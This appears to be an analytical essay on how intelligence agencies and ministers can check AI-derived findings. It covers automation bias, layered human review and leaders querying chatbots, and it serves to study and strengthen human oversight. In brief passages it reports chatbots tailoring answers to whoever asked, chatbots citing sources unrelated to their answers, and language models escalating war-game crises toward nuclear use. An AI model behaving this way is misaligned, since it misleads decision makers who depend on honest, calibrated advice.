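| Moderate precision, the lowest level offered | 0.59 |
| Control shared between human and machine | 0.68 |
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Used to collect intelligence | 0.68 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0.47 |

Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with trust falling by 0.31 from the lowest number of deaths to the highest. International regulation raised trust by about 0.1 compared with no regulation. It made no clear difference whether China, Russia or an ally had also adopted the technology, which is surprising because people often justify military AI by pointing to competitors.

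The survey is weaker evidence about advice to leaders than the paper suggests. The officers answered questions about a technology that the US Army uses in a large war, not about an assessment given to a minister. They were also told how many civilians would die and how many soldiers the technology would save, which no leader knows beforehand. Lushenko suggests that later surveys could describe strategic decisions explicitly. The survey also measured trust, which is an attitude, so the results do not show whether these officers would have rejected wrong advice. The West Point experiment tried to test that behavior.

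Still, the officers' trust changed with information about precision and human control. The Foreign Secretary received neither kind of information with the voice match, so he could not adjust his trust in the same way.

Another study, whose abstract appears in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), found strong aversion to algorithmic advice on military action, especially where collateral damage would be high. Explanations of the advice reduced that aversion and, according to the abstract, led people to evaluate the advice more thoughtfully. It would be useful to know whether they also rejected more of the wrong advice, because an explanation that only makes people more willing to agree would be a problem for a challenger.

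### When a paper should mention AI

The officials in the exercise were cautious because they knew that the findings came from AI. Yet Hughes and colleagues advise against labelling every use of AI, so ministers may not know when AI produced a finding, and their scepticism about AI may then offer no protection.

There are good arguments for not mentioning some uses of AI in a final paper. If a tool only helped to corroborate a source, mentioning it could complicate the paper for no benefit. One interviewee worried that detail about a tool might make readers give its findings more weight and ignore other sources. Analysts also remain responsible for taking a model's error rates into account before writing a judgement. Interviewees generally thought that most final papers would need only a statement that AI had been used.

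The argument from the analyst's responsibility weakens as automation bias increases. An analyst who accepted the voice match without listening to the recording may consider the general's location a settled fact and honestly answer no when asked whether AI was important to the assessment.

Minor uses of AI can also add up. A translation program may have handled all 40 calls that an assessment cites. Each use looks peripheral because the analyst could lose any one call without changing her judgement. But if the program has been translating "water" as "fuel", all 40 translations are wrong.

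Bryson (2026) takes a stricter view in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, arguing that people should always say where their knowledge comes from so that others can check it. An agency could largely meet this demand by recording every use of AI in its provenance log and mentioning only the important uses in the intelligence paper.

To find which programs are important enough to mention in a paper, a colleague could remove everything that depended on a particular program and ask whether the key judgement would change. Without the voice match, "likely" might become "realistic possibility", and without the translation program there might be no assessment at all, so the paper should mention both. Removing the spelling checker would change nothing. Someone other than the paper's author should do this for each program rather than for each output.

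This is close to the test in America's Directive 505, which is whether AI produced or substantially influenced the intelligence. Hughes and colleagues wanted PHIA to write guidance on where the British threshold should be, but the standards PHIA published a year later do not set one.

How a paper describes its use of AI also matters. "AI contributed to this assessment" could make one minister distrust the whole paper and another trust it more. Stating that "a program identified the commander's voice, and no linguist has confirmed it" would give both ministers a specific point to question.

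### Technical annexes and expert briefings

Hughes and colleagues recommend a layered approach, in which the assessment stays readable for everyone and technical details are available on request, for example in an annex. This would have helped the officials who asked how the classifier had been trained, and the others would not have had to read the technical details.

But an annex available on request reaches mainly the people who know enough to request it, and in the exercise these people already dominated the discussion. The warning about noisy lines could change the decision, so it belongs in the main paper, and the annex can hold the other error rates. A minister could also ask someone in his private office to read every annex and tell him about anything that might change his mind. Some annexes would reveal exactly what GCHQ can recognise, so fewer people may be allowed to read them than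 to read the assessment itself.

The second proposal is a short, optional briefing just before a major decision that depends on AI-enriched intelligence. The Joint Intelligence Organisation and the National Security Secretariat would organise it, drawing on the government's network of scientific advisers. Demand for this was clear. One official in the exercise could not have made a policy decision without first discussing the model with experts, and participants considered a technical expert in the room essential.

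An expert who gives such a briefing ten minutes before the meeting can explain why a voice match on a noisy line is weak evidence, but there may be no time to find a linguist who knows the general's voice. A written note the day before would give staff time to act on any questions it raised.

If the briefing is optional, ministers who are overconfident about AI are probably the most likely to skip it. For a decision such as whether to use force, it would be better to make the briefing a normal part of the meeting and let the chair cancel it for a stated reason.

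An expert may also reassure people too much. Ministers may respond to the word "accreditation" much as the West Point cadets responded to "extensive testing". The briefer should come from outside the team that built or bought the program, and should have to name the conditions in which it performs worst.

Decision makers may not understand even a good briefing. Hughes and colleagues recall that Boris Johnson, as prime minister, struggled with key terms, statistics and graphs during the Covid-19 pandemic, despite expert scientific advice. They also recommend basic AI training for decision makers and their staff. Such training could help a minister ask better questions, but Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a little knowledge may make people rely on AI more.

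### Groupthink in the meeting

A minister who has doubts must raise them in front of colleagues. Groupthink is the tendency of a close group to value agreement so much that its members stop testing their shared view. After the Iraq Inquiry, the Ministry of Defence published *The Good Operation* (2018), a handbook that warns against groupthink and encourages everyone involved in planning to challenge. Sir Jeremy Heywood, then Cabinet Secretary, told MPs that the spirit of challenge inside a meeting mattered more than which meetings ministers held.

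AI could make groupthink worse by giving everyone the same starting point. Suppose the Foreign, Defence and Home Secretaries each bring a briefing from their own department, and all three briefings place a general at the border. Each department copied this from the same AI voice match, yet it sounds as if all three reached the conclusion independently. A minister may also find it harder to dispute what seems to be a measurement than to argue with a colleague.

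AI might also help. Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler argued in 2024 that it could reduce misperceptions by helping leaders understand an adversary's fears. A model could, for example, explain how the port looks to a general who believes that London is arming his neighbour. But its advice can be dangerous. In war games that Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran in 2024, language models escalated crises rapidly and sometimes recommended nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old and current ones may behave differently, but the result is a reason to test them in similar games.

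A common proposal combines AI education for leaders, challengers with a clear mandate, and institutions whose senior people welcome bad news. This is plausible because each part covers a weakness in the others. An educated minister still needs someone to tell him what the briefing paper omitted, and a challenger can do little if the minister won't listen. But the case for the proposal rests mostly on history and analogy, not on experiments with leaders.

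Britain already has a body that could do some of this work. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence set up the Secretary of State's Office of Net Assessment and Challenge, which uses red teams, war games and outside experts to test assumptions. Defence Intelligence provides information to rebut the office's own papers. The office could question a voice match as readily as any other assumption, but only if someone told it about the match.

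Allies can also slow a group down, because if an American official asks how the British know where the general is, someone will have to find out. The delay could do harm in a real emergency, but an ally that did not receive the same voice match is one of the few participants who can offer an independent view.

As a simpler step, the chair could invite people without technical knowledge to speak first, before the scientific adviser and before the chair gives a view. In the Turing Institute exercise, such people fell silent, and silence is easy to mistake for consent. Their questions may be basic, but a basic question such as "Has anyone listened to the call?" can be useful.

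### Leaders who ask AI themselves

Leaders looked for ways around their intelligence agencies long before chatbots existed. Before the Iraq war, a Pentagon policy office under Douglas Feith produced its own account of links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Feith said it was healthy to criticise the CIA's intelligence, while Senator Carl Levin accused the office of manipulating intelligence to support the administration's policy. Setting up that office took staff and money, and Congress could later question the people involved. A leader can now get an alternative assessment from a chatbot in a minute, with few other people there to testify about it later.

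In the best-known case, President Trump reportedly spent hours in the Oval Office in December 2025 putting questions to Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, while Musk was visiting. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Time magazine's account, which relies on an official who was present. Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok replied that Maduro was repressive and deeply unpopular and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. Trump ordered the capture the following month, people celebrated in the streets, and he reportedly concluded that Grok was ingenious.

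According to AFP's *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026), there is no evidence that the chatbot determined the operation. The exchange still shows what a leader may miss by asking a chatbot without an assessment team. The answer was reasonable, but "many would celebrate" does not rule out many others taking up arms, and it leaves open who would govern afterwards. A team should have raised both points without being asked, and given a probability so that someone could later score the forecast. One correct forecast is weak evidence of skill, since a forecaster who is right only 60% of the time will still impress most first-time users.

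The question was also sensitive, because anyone with access to it could have learned that the president was considering Maduro's capture. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* that two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to Trump in October 2026 to ask for a closed-door briefing on security, contracts and records. They argue that his questions and Grok's answers are presidential records, which the law requires him to preserve. Raskin and Garcia are political opponents of the president, but their point about records would apply to any leader. Without the exact question and answer, nobody can check later whether the wording encouraged a particular reply.

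The wording is partly known in a South Korean case, though it concerned cabinet procedure, not intelligence. 观察者网's *事关国政，李在明：我问过AI了* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the newspaper Chosun Ilbo, describes how President Lee Jae-myung defended his decision to let the heads of two new investigation and prosecution agencies attend cabinet meetings. Lee said he had asked Google's Gemini and posted its answer, in which Gemini called the claim that they could not attend sophistry. When the newspaper asked Gemini whether their attendance was right, Gemini replied that it was uncommon and that these officials were not, in principle, among the attendees.

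The two answers do not quite contradict each other, because something can be legal and still unusual, but each suited the person who asked. An adviser who had seen both would have told Lee that his critics mainly worried about the political neutrality of investigators, a concern that a legal answer could not settle.

Asking a chatbot for its sources is only a partial remedy. Bryson warns that a chatbot may name a source that had no part in producing its answer. A reader can still check whether the source supports the claim, but someone must be given time to do so. On secret matters, the decisive source may be one no public chatbot has seen, such as the agent in the army's supply branch.

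These two cases can't show how common the practice is, and a ban would probably drive it onto leaders' private phones. It would be more realistic to give ministers a secure assistant that records each exchange. If an answer might influence a decision, the private office would send it to the assessment staff and ask what is missing. Some ministers will dislike having their half-formed questions on file, so the rules should restrict who can read them. The assessment staff would also learn what ministers want to know and how quickly.

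### Which questions still help, and which come too late

"Is the AI accurate?" is a natural question for a minister and not a very useful one. In the voice-match example the honest answer is "99.99%". These would help him more:

- **Which finding would change your judgement most if it were wrong?** This takes the discussion straight to the voice match, whether or not the paper mentions AI.
- **How did we get that finding, and has a person checked the original?** The analyst can answer at once, and if nobody has listened to the recording, a linguist can often do so the same day.
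- **How often is the program wrong on material like this?** This asks for the error rate on noisy lines instead of the average.
- **What supports the finding that did not pass through the same program?** A satellite photograph of the general's command vehicle would count. A second department's briefing based on the same match would not.
- **Who disagrees, and what is their best reason?** The minister should ask to hear it from the person who holds the view.

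Even late questions about intelligence can prevent a disaster. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes how American forces prepared to act against a Chinese ship in spring 2026 because of a false AI-assisted report. *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026) reports that officials found the mistake only shortly before the planned operation.

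Other questions take weeks to answer, so a minister who first raises them at the meeting can only find out whether somebody has already done the work.

| What the minister would like to know | Why it is too late to start | What he can ask instead |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the program works on noisy lines | Engineers need hundreds of recordings with known speakers | Who tested it on such lines, and what did they find? |
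| What the triage program discarded | Linguists would have to hear thousands of calls | How many relevant calls could we have missed? |
| What the analyst would have thought without the model's draft | She has already read it | What did she write down before she opened it? |
| Whether the agent's own informant exists | SIS may need months to meet him | Has any of our officers met him? |

If the minister is told that nobody has done the work, he still has to decide. He can look for a step that makes sense whether or not the general is at the border. For example, he might send the embassy's families home and keep an aircraft ready for the staff while a linguist listens to the call. Evacuating everyone that night would be safer if an attack were coming, but it would leave Britain with nobody near the port who could find out whether the trucks carried fuel or water.

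## How layers of challenge strengthen or weaken one another

An imagery specialist, the all-source analyst and her manager each have a chance to catch a mistake in the truck count before it reaches the Foreign Secretary. If each of them, working alone, misses 10% of wrong figures, and their misses are independent, then all three will miss only 1 in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

That is too hopeful for most offices because the layers are not independent. If the manager trusts the specialist, the 10% no longer applies to how the manager treats figures the specialist got wrong.

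### The dependence formulas

Engineers who estimate accident risks at nuclear power stations have the same problem when one operator checks another. Swain and Guttmann drafted a method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980), and the final handbook followed in 1983. The method has five levels of dependence, and *Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) reproduces the formulas for them. In the table, *N* is a check's miss rate when the checker works alone, and the second column gives the check's miss rate after the previous check has failed.

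| Dependence | Miss rate after a failed check | If *N* is 10% | Wrong figures that pass all three checks, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 10% | 1 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 14.5% | 2.1 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 22.9% | 5.2 |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 55% | 30 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100 |

Low dependence is equivalent to assuming that the checker automatically repeats the earlier miss in one case in 20 and works normally in the other 19. Moderate dependence raises the automatic repeats to one case in seven, and high dependence to one in two.

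With high dependence, the specialist misses 100 of 1,000 wrong figures, the analyst misses 55 of those, and the manager misses about 30 of the 55. Adding a director as a fourth, equally dependent check would reduce the 30 to about 17. Making the third check independent instead would reduce the 30 to 5.5. For example, the manager could ask someone who has not read the draft to count the trucks in a different satellite's photograph. Training the manager to miss only 5% of wrong figures would hardly help, because under high dependence about 29 would still get through.

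The levels are expert judgements, and nobody has measured them for intelligence analysts. Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, explain a later method based on the handbook. They had no detailed guidance on choosing a level and told users to depart from the method's standard table if they could justify it. For successive checkers, the method assumes at least moderate dependence for the second and at least high dependence for the third. Under this rule, about 13 wrong figures in 1,000 would get through in the truck example. But Whaley and Kelly limit the rule to people who check an operator's work over his shoulder, so it may not suit a manager reading a draft.

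Herberger and Boring show that the formulas can also conflict with the laws of probability. Suppose that, of all wrong figures, the specialist misses 70% and the manager misses 4%. Even if the specialist missed every figure the manager missed, the manager would have missed only 5.7% of the figures the specialist missed (4 divided by 70). The formula for high dependence gives 52% for this share. The conflict does not arise when all the checks have the same miss rate, as in the table.

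The formulas also leave out negative dependence, in which one check's failure makes the next check more likely to succeed. For example, a manager who knows that the counting program confuses tankers with fuel trucks in haze can examine hazy photographs most closely. An agency should try to design checks like this, because together they can catch more errors than independent checks.

### What makes checkers miss the same error

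Whaley and Kelly think that dependence between major tasks comes from a shared misunderstanding of the situation. If an analyst mistypes 140 as 410, her manager is no more likely than usual to miss it. But if they both believe an army is about to attack, they will probably both accept a high count of fuel trucks without much thought.

Shared evidence can weaken several layers of challenge at once. If the specialist, the analyst and the manager all use the same photograph, none of them can discover that a cloud hid half the convoy. Shared software has a similar effect, since AI models often make the same mistakes.

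Reviewers can also become less careful when they see the previous verdict, especially if it came from someone reliable. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes an experiment in which people checked a document that a highly reliable colleague had already reviewed. They spent less time on it and missed more errors, but neither effect appeared when the colleague was less reliable. Reviewers in an intelligence agency may therefore check its best analyst's work least carefully.

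A checker who notices a problem may still keep quiet because others outrank her. Cymek cites interviews about double-checking medicines in which hospital staff described deferring to authority and neglecting the check when time was short. A junior linguist checking a translation might also defer if a director has already praised it.

Finally, a checker may believe someone else has done the work. The specialist may rely on the analyst to compare the count with other evidence, while the analyst assumes the specialist counted by eye. A form on which each person records what they checked and how would reveal this gap sooner than another signature would.

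Using different people or leaving a long gap between checks doesn't guarantee that the checks are independent, because everyone may have absorbed the same beliefs from the organisation. Whaley and Kelly argue that new information breaks dependence, provided that people do not explain it away. In their example, operators at a nuclear reactor stopped a leak within 17 minutes. If they had failed to recognise it, the falling water level would eventually have disturbed the pumps and set off alarms, forcing them to think again.

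Intelligence analysts seldom get an alarm like that. A manager who wants new information usually has to look for it, for example by listening to one of the original calls or reading the analyst's first estimate.

### Experiments with pairs of checkers

Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, tested whether two people resist automation bias better than one. According to Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, 144 students flew a simulated aircraft, 48 of them alone and the rest in pairs. A monitoring aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions, although accurate instruments were on the same screen.

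On average, the crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Adding a second person did not significantly change either number. If partners had made these errors independently, and either could have corrected the other, pairs would have missed roughly 0.6 events and followed roughly 1.8 wrong instructions on average.

The co-pilot had a limited chance to help, because only the pilot could press the buttons and the co-pilot had 75 multiplication problems to work on as well as watching the screen. The study therefore tested a distracted second checker, so its results are more relevant to a busy line manager than to someone whose only job is to challenge.

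Students who learned specifically about automation bias followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 among those with ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions had no significant effect, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction. The drop of about a third in commission errors (following wrong instructions) is somewhat more encouraging than Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training cannot prevent automation bias.

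Later experiments measured how hard people worked. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) asked 36 people to run a simulated chemical plant. One of their three tasks was to check an automated system against raw data. Over 144 rounds, people working alone made an average of 112 full checks, while those who thought a partner shared the job made 85.

At least one partner made a full check in 125 of the 144 rounds, which was not significantly more than one person managed alone. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. But if each partner had made full checks as often as people working alone, and had chosen which rounds to check independently, the total would have been about 137.

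Psychologists call this loss of effort social loafing. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Cymek found that people who shared the monitoring found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and that pairs as a whole did no better than one person. Suppose a linguist catches 90% of mistranslations when she alone is responsible. If sharing the job reduces her catches by a quarter, to 67.5%, she and a colleague with the same reduced rate will together catch about 89%, even if their misses are independent, so the agency pays for a second linguist without catching more mistranslations.

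When participants expected feedback on their individual performance, they checked about as much as people working alone, and pairs then did better than one person. An agency that plants errors in drafts to test its AI critic could provide this feedback by giving human reviewers the same drafts and privately telling each reviewer how many of the errors they found.

The partner can also be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students look for defects on circuit boards. Some checked boards that a robot had already inspected. The robot marked every defect correctly until it missed five near the end. The students who worked after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, while students working alone found 4.2.

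This is a rare measurement that can be compared with the handbook's levels. The students missed 16% of these defects when working alone and 34% after the robot had missed them. With *N* at 16%, moderate dependence predicts 28% and high dependence 58%, so the result is between the two and closer to moderate. The students who worked with the robot had uncovered almost all of each board and taken their time, so they apparently looked at the defects without noticing them. A manager who measures review by the minutes spent on a draft could miss this problem.

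The strongest evidence for a second checker comes from Cymek's 2024 experiments, in which people searched blurred images for a rare letter, as a stand-in for reading mammograms. In one experiment, where neither inspector in a pair could see the other's marks, people working alone found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%. Two people working independently at the solo rate would have found about 64% between them, so there was no sign of loafing.

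In the other experiment, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first. The marks were accurate until the final quarter, when they stopped even though nine targets remained. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors, but they found about as many of the nine unmarked targets as people working alone. Pairs again did much better than individuals.

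Cymek formed the pairs by combining results from people who had not actually worked together, and counted a target as found if either person marked it. In an agency, however, the analyst may overrule the colleague who found the error. Even so, these experiments suggest that double-checking can help. It seems to work best when checkers have no competing tasks and the errors are hard enough to find that one person misses many of them.

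Human reviewers can also contribute when the AI is already good. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked whether cases met the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can give when a defendant does not respond. Reviewers with an AI assistant caught most of its wrong recommendations, though they accepted some, and on most requirements they did at least as well as the AI alone.

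### Can extra checks make matters worse?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many American experts wanted more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan warned that extra guards could increase the danger. He gave three reasons, each of which has an equivalent in intelligence review:

- **Common-mode errors** are faults that make several parts of a system fail together. An extra guard might be working for the terrorists. An extra editor might delete the word "possible" before "fuel trucks", so that every later reader starts from the same mistake.
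- **Social shirking** means that each person does less because others share the job.
- **Overcompensation** means taking greater risks because of the apparent protection. An analyst might send a careless draft because three people will check it.

Sagan used simple calculations to show how shirking could cancel the benefit of adding guards. In one, a single guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends on the assumed numbers. He assumed instead that guards keep 85% or 95% of their effectiveness each time another joins. The table applies these assumptions to people checking a draft and gives the share of errors that at least one of them catches.

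| Checkers | Each loses 15 points per colleague | Each keeps 85% per colleague | Each keeps 95% per colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn considers the multiplying version more plausible, since many sites use large guard forces and the people running them apparently don't see effectiveness collapse beyond a handful of guards. He adds that larger groups can do things small ones can't, such as requiring two people to be present for a critical task. Nobody had public data on how effectiveness actually changes with the number of guards, so he wanted to get it from exercises with mock attackers.

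Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, objected that redundancy in Sagan's sense has little relevance to nuclear security and preferred an approach based on risk analysis. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, common-mode error and shirking. The simulation works out what follows from Sagan's assumptions, so it can't establish how strong these effects are among real guards or analysts.

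Cymek's second 2024 experiment provides a little evidence against overcompensation. Inspectors who knew that a colleague would see their marks did not become careless, and they took slightly longer than people working alone, although the difference could have been due to chance. An analyst may similarly take more care if the next person can see exactly what she checked.

Sagan's warning therefore implies that an agency should have to show what error a proposed new layer could catch that the existing ones miss, but it does not justify removing reviewers across the board. Bunn's idea of measuring performance in exercises would work well here, because planting errors in drafts is much cheaper than staging a mock attack on a power station.

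### How one source turns into four

Dependence between sources does similar damage, and software can hide it. Suppose a driver tells his brother on the phone that his unit has orders to cross the border. A program translates the call, and a summarising tool rewords the claim for the morning digest. Another program reads the digest and adds "crossing order" to a database of military events. GCHQ also shares the digest with an ally, whose analysts use it in a report that returns to London the next day.

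The all-source analyst searches for evidence of an order and finds four records. They have different dates, reference numbers and wording, so they look like four sources.

Suppose she had put the chance of an attack at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. She thinks a driver is three times as likely to make this remark if an attack is coming as if it is not. One remark should raise the odds to 3 to 4, or a 43% chance. If she treats the four records as independent, she multiplies the odds by three four times and gets 81 to 4, or 95%. Because software copied one man's remark, her judgement has moved from "realistic possibility" to "almost certain" on the Probability Yardstick.

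Deduplication software may not help, since it usually compares wording and each tool has rephrased the claim. The analyst needs to trace each record to its original item. A provenance log lets her do this inside one agency, but the ally may have withheld the origin to protect it. She can still ask whether the ally's report relies on anything London supplied, which the ally can often answer without naming a source.

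Some repetition is useful. If two linguists translate the call separately and both hear "cross", a translation error is less likely. But their agreement does not show whether the driver had seen an order or was repeating a rumour. The analyst should therefore ask which mistake each extra record could have revealed.

False corroboration can also make the people who check the draft less likely to challenge it. The manager might have questioned an assessment that relied on one phone call, but four references look like thorough work. A specialist who suspects that the driver was boasting may dismiss that suspicion because everyone else's evidence seems to agree.

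### The cost of too much challenge

Checks also stop some true reports. If each of three independent layers wrongly rejects 5% of the true reports it receives, 85.7% get through all three (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95) and the agency loses about 14%. The next table starts with 900 true reports and 100 wrong ones. As before, each layer misses 10% of the wrong reports.

| Independent layers | Wrong reports that get through | True reports lost |
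|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 45 |
| 2 | 1 | 88 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 128 |

The first layer stops 90 wrong reports and loses 45 true ones. The third stops about one more wrong report and loses another 41 true ones, so it is worth having only if acting on a wrong report does about 45 times as much harm as losing a true one. That could be the case for a report that might start a war, but it is very unlikely for a routine report on fuel prices.

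If all three layers tended to reject the same true reports, together they would lose fewer than 14% of true reports, and only 5% if they rejected exactly the same ones. Making a check more independent can therefore catch more errors but also lose more true reports. Cymek's pairs who could not see each other's marks found far more targets than individuals, but also raised nearly twice as many false alarms, 3.0 compared with 1.6 over 320 images.

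An agency can avoid much of the loss by letting most layers attach a doubt to a report without blocking it. The Foreign Secretary would then read that an agent has reported an order to attack, and that the validation team doubts the agent could have seen the order. This works only if the notes are short and fairly rare, because a minister who finds six doubts under every report will probably stop reading them.

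Delay can do as much harm as rejection, and it grows quickly as reviewers get busier. Suppose checks take an hour on average, some much longer than others, and reports arrive at random. In a standard queueing model, a reviewer who is busy half the time takes about two hours to return a report, including the wait, while one who is busy 90% of the time takes about ten. Three reviewers that busy, working one after another, would take about 30 hours. If the army can reach the port in 24 hours, the warning would arrive too late to evacuate anyone.

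Agencies can shorten the review by having the three reviewers work at the same time. This also stops them from seeing one another's verdicts, which should make their checks more independent. They may duplicate some work, and someone has to reconcile their comments. For an urgent warning, the agency can send the report at once, marked as unchecked, and send the results of the review later. It then needs a reliable way to reach everyone who read the first version.

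### Where to spend a fixed number of reviewer hours

Reviewers do not always focus their effort where it is most useful. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which people were asked to oversee an AI that graded students' tests. Most participants set out to grade every test themselves and compare their marks with the AI's. Some then suggested concentrating on tests where the AI seemed more likely to make mistakes, such as those with unusual answers or with zero or full marks, and on tests where a few missing points would make a student fail.

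Choosing the right outputs for people to review can save a lot of work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, possibly because the second system gave better signs of which outputs were wrong. If each check took ten minutes, the difference for 1,200 translated calls would be about 19 hours.

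Whether a check is worth making depends on the effort it takes, the chance of an error and the harm the error would do. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example in which an AI reviewer checks drafts written by another AI. Each lookup takes three minutes, and a missed error wastes ten hours. A full check needs nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it saves time on average when more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error (27 divided by 600).

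A partial check can be worthwhile at a lower error rate than a full check. The AI reviewer caught 32% of the errors with a single lookup, about twice as many as a random lookup would have. On these figures, one lookup is worth making if at least about 1.6% of drafts contain an error. Human reviewers may be worse at guessing which line is wrong, but the result suggests giving a quick, targeted check to many papers that don't justify a full one.

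The timing of checks also affects which errors reviewers can find. Suppose reviewers have 100 hours a week, enough to replay 600 of the 1,200 calls a program has translated, and they recognise 90% of the mistranslations they hear. Analysts cite 60 calls to support their key judgements, and three of these are mistranslated. Another three calls should have supported a key judgement, but mistranslations made them look irrelevant.

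| Where reviewers look | Hours | Wrong citations found, out of 3 | Overlooked calls found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, at 600 calls chosen at random | 100 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Late, at the 60 cited calls | 10 | 2.7 | 0 |
| At the 60 cited calls, then 540 of the others | 100 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

Late review finds as many important errors as early review in a tenth of the time, but it cannot find the calls that analysts overlooked. Using both finds four of the six important errors. The figures for late review assume that reviewers listen to the recording before they read the draft. If they read the draft first and rely heavily on it, they will find only about 1.35 of the three wrong citations.

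Early review is more valuable when errors share a cause. If early reviewers notice that a program turns "water" into "fuel", one correction may fix a dozen papers. Late reviewers may correct the word in one draft without learning that the others have the same problem.

Review by stakes allocates time according to the decision each paper may inform. Suppose a team has those 100 hours to review 20 papers, two of which may lead ministers to use force. An equal split would give each paper five hours, but the team could spend 30 hours on each of those two and just over two hours on each of the others. The extra time will probably help more if reviewers use it to look for new evidence than if they reread the same draft.

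| Where the hours go | Conditions that favour it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Early, on sources and tools | One source or tool feeds many papers, faults repeat, or the original material will soon be gone | Reviewers check many items that nobody will use |
| Late, on drafts | Few of the collected items matter, or the reasoning is more doubtful than the facts | Reviewers have little time and cannot see what earlier stages discarded |
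| By the stakes of the decision | The harm from errors varies widely, and someone can identify the dangerous decisions in advance | A routine paper may become important after its review |

Most agencies will need a mixture. The stakes should determine how much review time each paper gets, and the likely type of error should determine whether reviewers spend it on the original material or the argument. It would also be sensible to keep perhaps ten of the 100 hours for papers chosen at random. Otherwise the agency will learn little about errors in the papers it considers safe, and their authors will know that nobody is likely to check those papers.

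*Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, points out that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, and recommends recording what triggers action. Its experiment covered one task and one model and did not observe reviewers' decisions, but the recommendation makes sense for intelligence. One trigger for a new check should be a change in how somebody wants to use an intelligence paper. For example, the weekly truck count may have been a routine product for a year, with at most two hours of review, before an official proposes using it to decide whether to evacuate the embassy. The official should have to request a new check before using it that way.

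## Two false reports followed through every stage

An Iraqi refugee code-named Curveball told a story about germ factories on trucks. It began as one item in a large file on Iraq's weapons. Three years later it was part of the American case for war, although it had never passed a check strict enough for that use. The failure did not involve AI. A presidential inquiry usually called the WMD Commission published a detailed account of it in March 2005.

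In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an American analyst asked a chatbot about the cargo of a Chinese ship. The analyst reported that the ship carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and commanders who received the report prepared to have the ship boarded. People who spoke to CNN said the report was false.

### Why nobody validated Curveball

Curveball, who had trained as a chemical engineer, reached Germany in 1999 and asked for asylum. He told German intelligence that he had worked on mobile plants for making biological weapons and had been on site when an accident killed 12 technicians. The Germans shared his account with the Defense HUMINT Service, the branch of the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) that gathered intelligence from people. The service circulated almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001.

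The Germans would not let the Americans interview Curveball, so the Defense HUMINT Service could not validate him properly, and it did not think validation was its job. Its officials told the WMD Commission that it only passed on his reports and that analysts should decide whether he was credible. The analysts had the reports but no access to him, so each side could leave the checking to the other.

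One American did meet Curveball before the war, a Defense Department doctor who took a blood sample in May 2000 to check for signs of exposure to germ weapons. The doctor thought Curveball had a hangover, and noticed that he spoke English, although the Germans had said he didn't. Both observations were reasons to ask more about him, though neither could show whether the trucks existed. The doctor told colleagues, but his concerns did not reach the people who read the reports.

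### How analysts explained away the evidence against him

Part of Curveball's story could be checked against independent evidence. He had described trucks driving in and out of a building, but satellite photographs showed a wall across their route. Analysts decided that the Iraqis might have put up a temporary wall to hide the route from satellites. That was possible, but the same reasoning could have reconciled almost any photograph of the site with his story.

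In an April 2002 message, another allied service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, but that it was inclined to believe much of his reporting because the technical detail was so good. The CIA's weapons analysts, at a centre called WINPAC, gave more weight to the detail than to the behaviour.

That October the American agencies issued a joint assessment of Iraq's weapons, called a National Intelligence Estimate. In earlier estimates they had written that Iraq could have biological weapons, but now they wrote with high confidence that it did. Curveball was a major reason for the change.

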